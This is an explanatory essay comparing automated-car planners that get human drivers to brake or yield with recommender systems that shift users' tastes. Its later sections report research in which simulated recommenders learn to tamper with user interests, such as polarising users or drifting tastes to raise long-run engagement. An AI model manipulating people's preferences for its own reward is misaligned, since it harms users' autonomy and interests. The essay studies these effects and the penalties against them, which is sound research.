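# Whether steering a person's momentary actions differs from changing their preferences

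## The two cases and the terms used to compare them

Automated systems that deal with people also influence them. An automated car that needs to change lanes in dense traffic can start moving into the gap in front of another car, whose human driver will usually brake. A recommender system, the software that picks and orders the posts in a social media feed, can show a person slightly different material every day, and after some months that person may like different things. In both cases, the baseline for judging how much the system influenced the person is what they would have done or become without it.

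The first case comes from *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016), which describes a car that "merges in front of a human to get them to slow down". The car's planning software finds this manoeuvre by predicting how the human driver will respond. The second case comes from *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which notes that the content of a feed can affect behaviour, mood, beliefs and preferences, and focuses on preferences.

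On one natural view, the two cases differ in kind because the car changes only the driver's action, while the feed changes the user's goals. The driver brakes but still wants to get home without a collision or much delay. If this view is right, rules for cars can deal with safety and courtesy, and worries about manipulating what people want apply only to feeds and AI assistants. If the distinction is less clear, some of those worries apply to cars too.

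### The terms

Researchers in both fields share a few terms. Most come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which software learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can.

The *state* is everything in the modelled situation that affects what happens next. In *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* (Sadigh, 2020), it consists of each car's position, speed and heading, together with the road and lane boundaries. For a feed, it might include the posts on offer and what the user has already seen. An *action* is what someone does at one step, such as a driver steering or accelerating, or a user picking a post from the feed.

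The two literatures mean different things by "state". Sadigh and colleagues write that their car's actions change "human state", but their examples are all movements: slowing down, switching lanes, and going first at an intersection. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses *cognitive state* to mean whatever in a person affects how they evaluate an outcome, including preferences, beliefs and moods.

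A *reward function* is a formula that scores outcomes. It can represent the goal that engineers give a system, or what a person wants. Sadigh writes the driver's reward as w · φ, where φ is a list of measurable features, such as the distances to other cars and to the lane edges, and w is a list of weights, one per feature. In their 2022 paper on recommenders, Carroll and colleagues write an item's value to a user in nearly the same way, as uᵀx, where x describes the item and u describes the user's tastes. A *preference* is a person's ranking of outcomes, which the weights (w or u) represent in these models. A driver may rank a fast journey above a slow one, and a feed user may rank cookery above politics. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) models drivers by their desired speed and desired headway, the distance they like to keep behind the car in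 front.

As an invented example, suppose a driver gains one point for every metre per second of speed and loses 50 points for being dangerously close to the car ahead. On a clear road, holding 30 metres per second scores 30 and slowing to 25 scores 25, so the driver stays at 30. When the automated car moves in close ahead, holding scores 30 − 50 = −20 and slowing still scores 25, so the driver slows. The driver's behaviour changes because the features have changed, while the weights are the same as before. Now suppose a feed user has a weight of 3 for cookery and 1 for politics. Offered one clip of each, the user picks cookery. If the weights are 1 and 3 six months later, the user picks politics from the same two clips. This time the weights have changed and the features have not.

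*Steering an action* means changing what a person does by changing the situation they face but not their preferences. *Changing a preference* means changing how the person ranks the same outcomes, so that they would choose differently in the same situation with the same information.

The words "with the same information" are needed because a new *belief*, meaning something a person takes to be true, can change a choice without changing any preference. A driver who believes that automated cars always give way will pull out in front of one. A user who has read in their feed that a restaurant poisoned its guests will eat elsewhere, though their taste in food hasn't changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes someone who buys fluoride toothpaste because it prevents cavities, stops believing that it does, and may then stop buying it. The entry counts this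 as a preference change caused by a change in belief, since the person now ranks toothpastes differently. But they still rank healthy teeth above cavities. For comparing the car with the feed, it is more useful to keep "preference" for the ranking of outcomes and to describe the toothpaste case as a belief changing a choice.

A *habit* is an action that a familiar cue sets off without the person weighing up the outcomes again. A driver may lift off the accelerator at the sight of any automated car, and a user may open the app whenever they wait for a bus. Whether a habit counts as a preference depends on how preference is defined. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, define preference as any mental process, conscious or automatic, that brings about a sense of liking or disliking, which includes habits. Under the narrower definition,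 a preference is a ranking of outcomes, and a habit can persist even when the person ranks another outcome higher.

The *horizon* is the number of steps ahead that a system counts rewards for when choosing what to do. In the standard formula, the system looks for the course of action with the highest expected sum of rewards from step 0 to step H − 1, where H is the horizon. A car planning a lane change might count rewards over the next few seconds. A feed with a horizon of one step counts only the next click, while a feed with a long horizon counts engagement over weeks or months, so changes in the user's tastes during that time affect the sum.

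### Four routes of influence

A system can change what someone does through the situation, their beliefs, their habits and expectations of the system, or their preferences.

The lane change influences the driver by changing the situation they are in, which behavioural scientists call choice architecture. The car occupies part of the road, and the driver responds to it. Feeds constantly do this too. A user can pick only from the list on the screen, and when a clip starts automatically, they no longer have to choose it.

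To influence people through their beliefs, a system must convey some message, though not necessarily in words. A feed can carry a true or false report, and a car can signal or creep forward in a way that suggests it will not stop. Habits and expectations of the system take longer to form because they come from repeated dealings with it. Drivers who meet the same kind of car every day learn what it tends to do, and users learn what they will probably find when they open the app. Such expectations are beliefs about the system itself, and its behavior keeps confirming or correcting them.

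Lastly, the person may start to rank outcomes differently. The standard example is the feed user who now prefers politics to cookery. A driver could in principle change in this way too, coming to enjoy unhurried driving and care less about speed after a year behind cautious automated cars.

An influence that changes only a person's situation or only their preferences is easy to classify. Influences that work through beliefs or habits fall between the two and are harder to classify. For example, Sadigh and colleagues' car sometimes backs up slightly at an intersection to get the human driver to go first. This changes the physical situation very little. The driver plausibly takes it as a sign that the car will wait, in which case the car influences the driver through a belief, even though its planner contains no explicit model of communication.

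Or suppose that automated cars have cut in on a driver fifty times, and the driver now leaves a larger gap whenever one is alongside. The driver acts differently than a year ago in the same situation. A changed preference could explain this, but so could habit or having learned what these cars do, and it is hard to tell which from the driver's behavior alone. Similarly, someone who watches more political clips in their feed than last year may like them more, may think politics has become more urgent, or may have got used to tapping whatever comes first.

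Some economists deny that preferences change at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1977 paper in which George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that addiction, habit, fashion and the effects of marketing are all compatible with stable preferences, because only information, or more precisely prices and income, changes. If they were right, the feed user's tastes would not have changed, and the supposed contrast with the driver would disappear. The entry gives reasons to doubt this view, including that people lose their childhood pleasures and find others, and it would be strange to insist that only their beliefs about those activities had changed.

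### Revealed, stated and endorsed preferences

To tell these routes apart, we need to find out what a person prefers. The simplest way is to watch what they choose. If someone takes X when Y was also available, the observer infers that they rank X at least as high as Y. Economists call a preference inferred this way a *revealed preference*. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further and proposed to define preferences in terms of choice, without referring to mental states at all. Philosophers who oppose this view reply that preferences are states of mind and choices are actions, and that a decision such as what to study depends on what a person believes will come of it as well as on what they value.

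Machine learning has largely adopted this inference. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, find it in several areas, including inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains chatbots on people's judgements of their answers. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) illustrates the first method with a self-driving car that has to merge into a congested freeway and models the driver already in the lane. Recommender research often assumes that the item a user is most likely to engage with is the one they find most rewarding. According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), current methods for fine-tuning language models still treat the preferences behind such data as static.

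These methods allow for mistakes. The most common model, Boltzmann rationality, gives each option c a probability proportional to exp(β E[U(c)]), where E[U(c)] is the option's expected utility, the average value the person can expect from it. When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, they pick the best option more reliably. But the model treats mistakes as random noise, so it counts a lapse that recurs in the same direction as a preference.

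Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, use a bowl of potato chips at a party to show why it is hard to infer what people want from what they do. When a guest has eaten nearly all the chips, the host could conclude that the guest loves them and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping that someone will take it away. Their model of a feed splits the user into an impulsive self and a forward-looking one. Whenever an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave, so a long session may be weak evidence that the forward-looking self wanted to stay.

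A driver's choices can also mislead simply because traffic limits them. In the simulations in *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents*, a human driver is stuck behind an automated car travelling at 19.86 metres per second. Software that only watches will infer that the human wants to drive at that speed, because the human never gets the chance to go faster.

A theory that equates preference with choice therefore blurs the line between steering and preference change. It may still count the lane change as steering if the observer records that a car was in the way, because the driver then chose from a different set of options and the observer need not infer a new preference. But an observer who records only speeds will conclude that the driver has come to prefer going slowly. The theory also leaves out beliefs and habits, so anyone who faces the same options and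 chooses differently has, by definition, different preferences, whether a rumour misled them, they fell into a routine or they came to like something new.

A *stated preference* is what a person says they prefer when asked, and it can add information that their choice doesn't show. A driver who has just braked for a car in the way may say that they would rather have kept going. This is consistent with their choice, because they preferred to brake given that the car was there, but would have preferred that it not be there. Franklin and colleagues note the usual weaknesses of stated preferences, that people may not report them honestly and that the phrasing of a question can sway the answer.

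People also have preferences about their own preferences. A smoker can want a cigarette and want not to want it, and philosophers call the latter wish a second-order preference. An *endorsed preference* is one that the person is content to have when they reflect on it. Stricter definitions count only what someone would prefer with full information, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy there is no easy way to work out what that would be. Economists make a related distinction between revealed preferences and *normative* ones, which represent a person's actual interests. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) lists five things that tend to make the two differ, most of which would be familiar to a user of feeds: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties,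 and choices whose benefits and drawbacks come at different times.

*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) questions whether revealed preferences have any authority over what an AI system ought to do, which seems a good reason to give endorsement more weight. But Franklin and colleagues observe that choosing calm reflection as the test of endorsement is itself a preference, and that some people feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives.

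The answer may also depend on when someone asks. In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues imagine a user, Bob, whose feed can turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Before that happens, Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy material, even if he later becomes a believer. Once he believes, he wants it always to show him such material, even if he later stops believing.

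## How an automated car gets a driver to brake

A planner for an automated car needs to predict how a driver will respond to the car's movements over the next few seconds, but it does not have to settle which of the driver's preferences are the real ones. Traditional planners treat the other car as a moving obstacle, predicting its path and staying out of its way. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) notes that cars that plan this way may never merge onto a highway, or may get stuck at four-way stops. Sadigh and colleagues tried to solve this by including the driver's reaction in the prediction.

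### The planner

The planner starts from an equation for how the situation changes from one step to the next:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u_A(t), u_H(t))

Here x is the state, u_A is the automated car's action, u_H is the human driver's action, and f describes the physics of the two cars. The automated car cannot set u_H, but it can affect u_H because the driver reacts to its actions. Engineers call a system underactuated when the controller can move some of its parts only indirectly, and this planner treats the driver as one of those parts.

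Next, the planner needs the driver's reward function, R_H, which is the sum of w · φ(x, u_A, u_H) over the horizon. Researchers choose the features φ by hand. In a companion paper by Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, the features include staying on the road and near the centre of the lane, a quadratic function of speed, and a bell-shaped penalty around every other vehicle that grows as the cars get closer. Researchers fit the weights w by inverse reinforcement learning. They record people driving in a simulator and search for the weights that make that driving most probable, under the Boltzmann assumption described earlier. If people regularly slow down to keep their distance, the fitted weight on distance will be large relative to the weight on speed.

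The planner can then predict the driver's best response to any plan the car might follow:

u_H*(x, u_A) = the u_H that maximises R_H(x, u_A, u_H)

And it chooses the car's own plan with that response already filled in:

u_A* = the u_A that maximises R_A(x, u_A, u_H*(x, u_A))

R_A is the car's reward function, which covers things like reaching its goal and avoiding collisions. The car carries out only the first step of the plan, observes what the driver does, and then plans again.

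Trying every possible plan would take too long, so the software begins with one plan and improves it in small steps. A small change to the plan affects the car's reward in two ways:

dR_A/du_A = ∂R_A/∂u_A + (∂R_A/∂u_H)(∂u_H*/∂u_A)

The first term is the direct effect, such as the car getting closer to its exit. The second is the effect through the driver, which is how much the driver's response shifts multiplied by how much that shift changes the car's reward. The software calculates the shift from the fact that, at the driver's best response, no small change in u_H would raise R_H. A planner that treats the driver as a moving obstacle in effect sets the second term to zero.

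### A merge with numbers

Suppose the car can wait or merge, and the driver in the next lane can keep their speed or brake. These invented numbers are penalties, or negative rewards, so each side does best with the lowest one.

| | Driver keeps speed | Driver brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Car waits | Car 5, driver 0 | Car 5, driver 2 |
| Car merges | Car 100, driver 50 | Car 0, driver 2 |

Braking carries a penalty of 2 for the driver, and a near-collision carries a penalty of 50. A planner that assumes the driver will hold a constant speed uses only the first column, so it compares a penalty of 5 for waiting with 100 for merging, and waits. A planner that models the driver's response first predicts what the driver would do in each case. If the car waits, the driver keeps their speed, because 0 is less than 2. If the car merges, the driver brakes, because 2 is less than 50. The planner therefore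 compares a penalty of 5 for waiting with 0 for merging, and merges. Sadigh and colleagues show the same contrast in their lane-change scenario, where the car merges behind the human when it treats them as an obstacle and ahead of them when it anticipates braking.

The driver's weights are 2 and 50 from start to finish, so the car has steered an action and left the preferences alone.

The car uses the driver's loss only to predict what the driver will do. If the driver's loss from braking were 40 instead of 2, they would still brake, and the car would still merge to save itself 5. For the driver's loss to count, engineers would have to add it to R_A, as designers of courteous planners do. The same mathematics can also benefit the person being influenced. Dragan describes a robot that hands people objects and shares their goal of avoiding awkward movements. People tend to choose the grip that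 is most comfortable at the handover, even if they will have to twist their arm later to put the object down. The robot holds the object so that the grip they choose is also comfortable when they put it down.

Merging is also worthwhile only if the prediction is reliable. If the driver brakes with probability p, merging has an expected penalty of 100(1 − p), which is below 5 only when p is above 0.95.

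### Why the car moves first

A real driver may think about how the car will react to them, just as the planner predicts how the driver will react to the car. The planner would then need to predict the driver's prediction of the car's prediction, and so on. Dragan gives three reasons not to solve this full game. First, solving it takes too much computation. Second, when the two sides have different reward functions, the game has many equilibria (stable pairs of strategies), and the planner cannot tell which one the driver is following. Third, people don't make everyday decisions by solving such games.

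The planner instead approximates the interaction as a *leader–follower game*, also called a Stackelberg game. The car, as leader, commits to a plan. In the model, the driver knows this plan in advance and chooses their best response to it without trying to change it. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues, 2018) argues that the approximation matches observed behaviour well because the car replans repeatedly.

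The approximation does give the car an advantage, though. Suppose the driver could commit first, perhaps by visibly closing the gap. If the driver will keep their speed regardless, the car's best response is to wait, so the car loses 5 and the driver loses nothing. Whoever commits first in this game gets the better outcome, and the planner always gives that role to the car. Some drivers will not act as followers, and with them the car has to detect the error and replan in time.

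*When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (2023) includes an experiment in which participants play a driver turning left at an intersection while an automated car approaches. The car scores 0 if it stops, 2 if it proceeds and the driver stops, and −8 if both proceed, because it then has to make an emergency stop. The participant scores 2 for turning in time and also stopping for the car, 1 for turning in time without stopping, and 0 for not turning in time. If the car always proceeds, the participant does better by proceeding too, scoring 1 instead of 0. But if the car stops with probability q, a participant who stops scores 2q on average, which is more than 1 when q is above one half. So the car can get drivers to stop for it only if they believe that it often stops for them. Its influence depends on that belief, whereas in the merge example the driver only has to see the car moving over.

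### Simulations and studies with drivers

The car that Sadigh and colleagues simulated merged ahead of a driver, backed up at an intersection, and blocked two lanes to get a driver to move to a third. Researchers get the car to produce a particular effect by including that effect in its reward function, R_A. At the intersection, R_A is higher if the human crosses first. Backing up makes it safer for the human to go, so going becomes their best response.

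The researchers also tested the planner on people in a driving simulator, comparing it with a planner that treated them as obstacles. According to Dragan, the results suggested that people's behaviour led to significantly higher reward for the car when it modelled their responses. This is evidence that the predictions were good enough to be useful, since a car that merged ahead of people who didn't brake would have scored badly. But the car's reward doesn't measure how the drivers felt about braking or whether they drove differently afterwards.

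Lazar and colleagues use the same planner to improve traffic as a whole, rather than to make a gap for one car. Automated cars can follow each other more closely than human drivers, so a road holds more traffic if the automated cars travel together in platoons. In their simulation, automated cars get human drivers to slow down, speed up or change lanes until the vehicles are in a better order. They calculate that the best arrangement can at most double a road's capacity compared with the worst allocation of cars to lanes. On a wide road, most of the possible gain comes from allocating cars to lanes well. Reordering the cars as well multiplies capacity by at most 2n/(2n − 1) on a road with n lanes, which is a 20 per cent increase on a three-lane road. Lazar and colleagues write that optimising the car's reward can implicitly "manipulate" the human driver's actions, but they use the word for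 a technical effect and do not discuss whether it is objectionable.

### Testing what kind of driver it is

Weights fitted to recordings of other people may be wrong for the driver in the next lane. In the merge example, the car must predict the driver's reaction with more than 95 per cent confidence, and a driver looking at a phone may not react at all. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), the extended version of the work, therefore adds a way to estimate the driver's weights during the encounter. The car can do this by watching the driver, or it can *probe*, which means to act in order to see how the driver reacts.

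In the companion paper on information gathering, the car keeps a probability for each type of driver, such as attentive and distracted. After each step it multiplies each probability by how likely that type was to do what the driver just did, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Part of the car's reward is the reduction in its uncertainty, so it favours probing the driver with actions to which the types would react differently.

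For instance, suppose the car starts with a 50 per cent probability that the driver is attentive and 50 per cent that they are distracted. If it stays in its lane, both types keep driving as before and it learns nothing. Suppose that when it nudges towards the driver's lane, an attentive driver slows with probability 0.9 and a distracted one with probability 0.2. If the driver slows, the probability that they are attentive rises to 0.45/0.55, or about 82 per cent. If they slow again after a second nudge, it rises to just over 95 per cent. If attentive drivers always brake for a full merge and distracted ones never do, that probability is barely high enough for the car to merge.

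Sadigh and colleagues tested probing with eight people aged 21 to 26, six men and two women, all licensed drivers with at least two years' experience. The participants drove in a two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each encountered both a probing car and a passive one, and drove attentively in some runs and while playing a phone game in others. In the three scenarios, the probing car nudged towards the participant's lane on a highway, braked in front of them, or inched into an intersection.

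The car estimated the probability that the driver was attentive. Across both versions of the car, this probability averaged 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. Probing produced more accurate estimates than watching for both groups, and the differences were statistically significant (p < 0.0001). But the analysis used repeated readings from only eight young drivers, so it is weak evidence of how well the method would work for drivers in general.

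The car limited its probing because its reward also included ordinary driving goals, such as avoiding collisions. When participants were distracted, it moved back into its own lane in the first scenario and braked less in the second. At the intersection, it stopped and even backed up to make room. Sadigh describes a similar safeguard for the lane change, where the car gives up the merge if it senses that the human is distracted.

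*Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* combines probing and steering in one procedure. A simulated car alternates between five seconds of watching and five seconds of probing to estimate how fast the driver behind wants to go. The driver's true desired speed is 25 metres per second. After 50 seconds, the probing car's best estimate is 23.56, much closer than the estimate from watching alone. Because this estimate is above a cutoff of 23, the car slows down to block the driver when there is a wide gap in the inner lane, and the driver changes lanes. The driver here is a car-following formula whose desired speed never changes.

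### Whether the driver's goals stay the same

Sadigh and colleagues set out to change the "human state", by which they mean the position and speed of the human's car. The 2018 article explicitly describes consequences for the human's actions "and thus the state of the human-driven car". The companion paper uses a separate term, "human internal state", for things like preferences, driving style and attention, which the car tries to estimate but not to alter.

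It would be easy to conclude that the planner leaves the driver's goals intact. But this is an assumption of the model and not something that the researchers found. The companion paper states it openly: the physical state changes in response to both cars' actions, while the internal state does not. In the gradient above, the car's plan affects the driver's response only through the situation. If the plan could also change the weights, the effect through the driver would need a further term:

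(∂R_A/∂u_H)(∂u_H*/∂w)(∂w/∂u_A)

The last factor is how much the weights shift when the car changes its plan. Holding w fixed sets this factor to zero, so the planner can't find a way to benefit from changing the driver's preferences, even though such a change could sometimes help the car. In the merge example, a driver who gives braking a penalty of 60 and the near-collision a penalty of 50 would rather risk the near-collision, so the car has to wait. If that driver's penalty for braking fell below 50, the car would not have to wait, which would reduce its own penalty by 5.

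The studies did not test the assumption either. They measured the car's reward and the accuracy of its estimates. To find out whether the drivers' preferences had changed, the researchers would have had to estimate each person's weights before and after the encounters, and compare any change with that in people who had met only cars that waited. The intersection experiment with the left turn couldn't have answered the question, because the experimenters gave participants their objectives.

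Fixed weights are still a reasonable assumption for a single merge that lasts a few seconds, because braking once probably wouldn't change how much someone cares about speed or safety. The assumption is less secure when drivers meet such cars every day, a case that a later section covers. Sadigh and colleagues note that people may adapt their preferences, and that a defensive driver might become more aggressive when the car probes them. They add that they have not tested whether people accept being probed.

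Reading w as a person's preferences is also a problem. To model distracted drivers, the companion paper takes the weights learned from ordinary driving and lowers the ones for avoiding collisions. This predicts the behaviour, since distracted drivers do get closer to other cars. But a driver playing a game on their phone presumably wants to avoid a crash as much as before, and has failed to notice the other car. The same eight participants drove in both conditions, so the model gave each of them two sets of weights depending on whether they were holding a phone. A change in a driver's fitted weights could therefore reflect a change in attention, as well as in the beliefs and habits discussed earlier.

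Later work has mostly refined how the car predicts the driver's response. *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (2025) describes a planner that aims to shape the human's predicted actions while planning the car's own. As in the 2016 planner, the state combines the human's state and the robot's, and changes with the actions of both. The new planner differs mainly in that it can adapt the roles in the leader–follower game, which addresses the weakness of always casting the car as leader. Despite the word "persuasive", adapting a driver's role is different from changing their weights, because a driver who yields in one encounter and insists in the next may rank the outcomes the same way both times. None of these planners, from 2016 to 2025, includes an equation by which the car's actions change what the driver wants.

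## How a recommender changes what people like

Some models of recommender systems include an equation that the car planners lack, which describes how the system's actions change what a person wants. These models describe a loop. The system shows the user a short list of items, and the user picks one, usually something close to their current tastes. The platform logs the pick as engagement, which counts as reward for the system. Seeing the list and choosing from it slightly change the user's tastes. The system then uses its record of past picks to draw up the next list, and the user chooses from it with these slightly different tastes.

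Some psychological research suggests that choosing can change what people like. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain.

The horizon matters for the feed user from earlier, who has a weight of 3 for cookery and 1 for politics. Suppose the system shows one clip at a time and earns the weight of that clip's topic. Each politics clip raises the politics weight by 1, up to a maximum of 6, while the cookery weight stays at 3. A system with a horizon of one step shows cookery, which earns 3 rather than 1. Over ten steps, showing only cookery earns 30, while showing only politics earns 45 (1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on the first five clips, then 6 on each of the other five), so a system with a horizon of ten steps shows politics.

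The two totals are equal at a horizon of five steps, and politics gives the higher total at any longer horizon. A system that counts those later rewards does best by accepting low engagement at the start to make the user easier to satisfy. In the notation used for the car, the factor ∂w/∂u_A is no longer zero.

Some tastes may be worth more to a platform than others. Carroll and colleagues point out in their 2022 paper that a platform may have more content for some tastes, and that people with strong preferences may engage more than people with neutral ones. This matters if engineers reward long-run engagement and the feed can affect tastes, even if the engineers don't want any particular change in users.

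A one-step horizon removes the incentive to change the user but doesn't stop the user from changing. If cookery clips also raised the cookery weight, the one-step system would keep strengthening that interest, even though it ignores this effect when choosing clips.

### Learning to exploit the loop

A system may never learn to change its users, even if doing so would improve its performance. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive *hidden* when a learning system behaves as if the incentive were absent. They worried that engineers might rely on an incentive staying hidden and then expose it by changing the training method.

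Their simplest test is a game that a program plays against its own past choices. By cooperating, the program loses half a point now and gains one point at the next step. A program that maximises only its immediate reward should therefore never cooperate, and programs trained in the ordinary way almost never did. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the programs often cooperated, even though each one was still learning only from its immediate reward. One reason is that programs that had cooperated earlier were now scoring well, so they were more likely to be copied.

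The researchers found a similar effect in a simulated news feed. Showing a user an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training made the recommender's predictions accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further. The drift itself proves little, because the researchers built it into the simulation. The increase in drift is more useful evidence, because it came from a change in training method while the recommender's stated goal stayed the same.

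The mix of users also changed because some types of user stopped coming. This matters when measuring preference change on a platform, because if the cookery fans leave, the average user likes politics more even though no individual's tastes have changed.

Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the programs through separate copies of the environment so that none of them benefits from its own earlier actions. It worked well in the simple tests but not in the simulated news feed.

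Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied systems designed to have a long horizon. In their causal diagram, a recommendation affects the user's hidden interests, which affect later clicks, which determine the reward. This path gives the system a *control incentive* over the user's interests, meaning that it can raise its reward by changing them. They call the resulting behaviour *user tampering*. By their definition, a system exploits user tampering if, in some situation, it recommends something it would not have learned to recommend if recommendations had no effect on later interests.

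In their simulation, a program makes 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40 per cent chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance for each of the other two. The researchers added a rule, based on studies of social media users, that articles from the opposing side make people more partisan. Each right-wing article therefore makes this user more likely to click left-wing articles later, up to a maximum of 75 per cent.

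With a left-wing user, the program learned to try centrist and left-wing articles for roughly the first quarter of the session, which revealed what kind of user it had. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing articles, which the user rarely clicked. In the second half it showed left-wing articles, which the user now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it kept to the initial tastes of the centrist user, whom it could not polarise.

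Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the program with a simple recommender that chose sources at random for ten steps and then stuck to whichever had done best. It earned similar rewards, so tampering gained the program little. Even so, the program learned to tamper every time the researchers retrained it.

The recommender in this simulation changes a set of click probabilities. Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, so their result does not distinguish a user who has come to like left-wing articles from one who has come to believe that the right is dangerous. They also acknowledge that their setting is far simpler than a real platform. The program had only three sources to choose from and one fixed rule of polarisation to learn.

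### Predicting preference shifts and penalising them

Carroll, Dragan, Russell and Hadfield-Menell, in the 2022 paper, asked how a platform could predict such changes before it deploys a recommender. Engagement with the item a user picks at step t is u_t · x_t, which is the earlier formula with a time step added because tastes can now change. If a user has weights (3, 1) for cookery and politics, their engagement with a politics clip (0, 1) is 3 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1. If the weights become (1, 3), engagement with the same clip rises to 3.

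A platform can't observe u_t, but it has records of which lists people saw and what they picked. The researchers train a neural network on these records to estimate a user's next preferences from their history. A fixed rule, the Boltzmann model described earlier, turns these estimates into a predicted pick, and training adjusts the network until its predictions match what users picked. The network can then simulate users. A new recommender draws up a list, the network simulates a pick, the software adds both to the history, and the process repeats. This forecasts how tastes would change under a recommender that nobody has used yet.

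The forecast doesn't show whether a change is bad. Carroll and colleagues therefore choose a few changes they are fairly willing to trust, called *safe shifts*, and measure how far the changes under a recommender depart from them. The crudest safe shift is no change, which makes the user's initial preferences the baseline. Since people's tastes also change without a recommender, the researchers add a second baseline, the "natural" shift. Ideally this would be how tastes would develop if the user could see and take in all the available content. In practice they use the tastes a user would develop with a recommender that picks items at random.

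The distance from a safe shift is the expected value of this sum over all steps:

D = Σ (x_t · u_t − x_t · u_t^safe)

The formula scores each pick twice, once by the tastes the user developed under the recommender and once by the safe tastes. In the example above, a politics clip scores 3 under the new weights and 1 under the initial weights, so it adds 2 to the distance.

The measure covers only the items that the user picks, so it leaves out interests the user has dropped. Suppose the user's cookery weight falls from 3 to 0, their politics weight stays at 1, and they now pick only politics clips. The measured distance from their initial preferences is zero, although they have lost their favourite interest.

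To train a recommender that avoids unsafe shifts, the researchers change its reward. The new reward gives equal weight to three measures: the engagement that users' picks produce under their current tastes, the engagement the same picks would have produced under their initial tastes, and the engagement they would have produced under their natural tastes. A recommender that makes users love something they would otherwise have disliked scores well on the first measure and badly on the other two.

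The researchers tested this on simulated users whose tastes are positions on a circle and start near 130 degrees. At each step, the users' tastes shift towards ones they expect the feed to satisfy. Users near 80 and 270 degrees choose less randomly, which makes them more profitable, so a recommender gains by moving others there. The results below are averages over 1,000 simulated users, and rounding affects the totals.

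| Recommender | Value by current tastes | Value by initial tastes | Value by natural tastes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short horizon, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender without a penalty produced the most engagement by driving users into one small region of the circle, far from where they began. Judged by their initial tastes, their eventual choices were worth about nothing. The short-horizon recommender moved users in the same direction, but less strongly. On the summed metric, the unpenalised long-horizon recommender did 35 per cent worse than the unpenalised short-horizon one, which did 40 per cent worse than the penalised long-horizon one.

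The 35 per cent gap is the more informative figure. The researchers trained the penalised recommender to maximise the same sum they later used to compare the systems, so it was likely to win. Neither unpenalised system had that advantage. The penalty also reduces engagement by current tastes from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues call this reduction slight, but a company that sells advertising might disagree.

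A real platform can't look up its users' true preferences, so it would have to rely on the network's estimates. When the researchers used those estimates to train and score the long-horizon systems, the penalised one still scored better. But the network estimated the unpenalised system's sum at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36, so it greatly overrated the system for which a warning was most needed.

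Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive, and they note that real settings may differ. They use "preferences" to mean whatever drives a person's behaviour in the moment, so the vector u_t can include habits and beliefs as well as tastes.

### What followed the simulations

In all three projects, the users change because researchers wrote a rule that changes them. *SimUSER* (2025) describes a later approach in which language models simulate the users. In one scenario, the recommender showed 50 such users only action and horror films, and the researchers periodically asked them to rate 500 random films. The users tended to rate action and horror films higher, particularly after more than 20 pages of recommendations. The researchers didn't have to specify how much each film would change a user's taste. But a language model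 may produce this pattern because people have written about it, so the result is still weak evidence about real viewers.

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out that a system with an incentive to influence people may fail to act on it, for example because it has too little data, and that a system can also influence people without any incentive to do so. In 2024 Carroll and others extended the problem to any person whose reward function an AI system can change, a model discussed in a later section. Kanwal and Tran propose that AI designers should govern how preferences develop. They distinguish short-term wants, practical goals, identity and lasting values, and argue that each can change. A single vector fitted to clicks would mostly capture the short-term wants.

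### Experiments on people's real feeds

Testing these ideas on deployed systems is difficult because, as Carroll, Chan and colleagues note, platforms rarely let outsiders monitor them. Researchers have found ways around this, such as browser extensions that reorder a feed before the user sees it. Their experiments can show whether a different feed changes people, but not whether a platform's own algorithm has learned to change people because doing so increases its reward.

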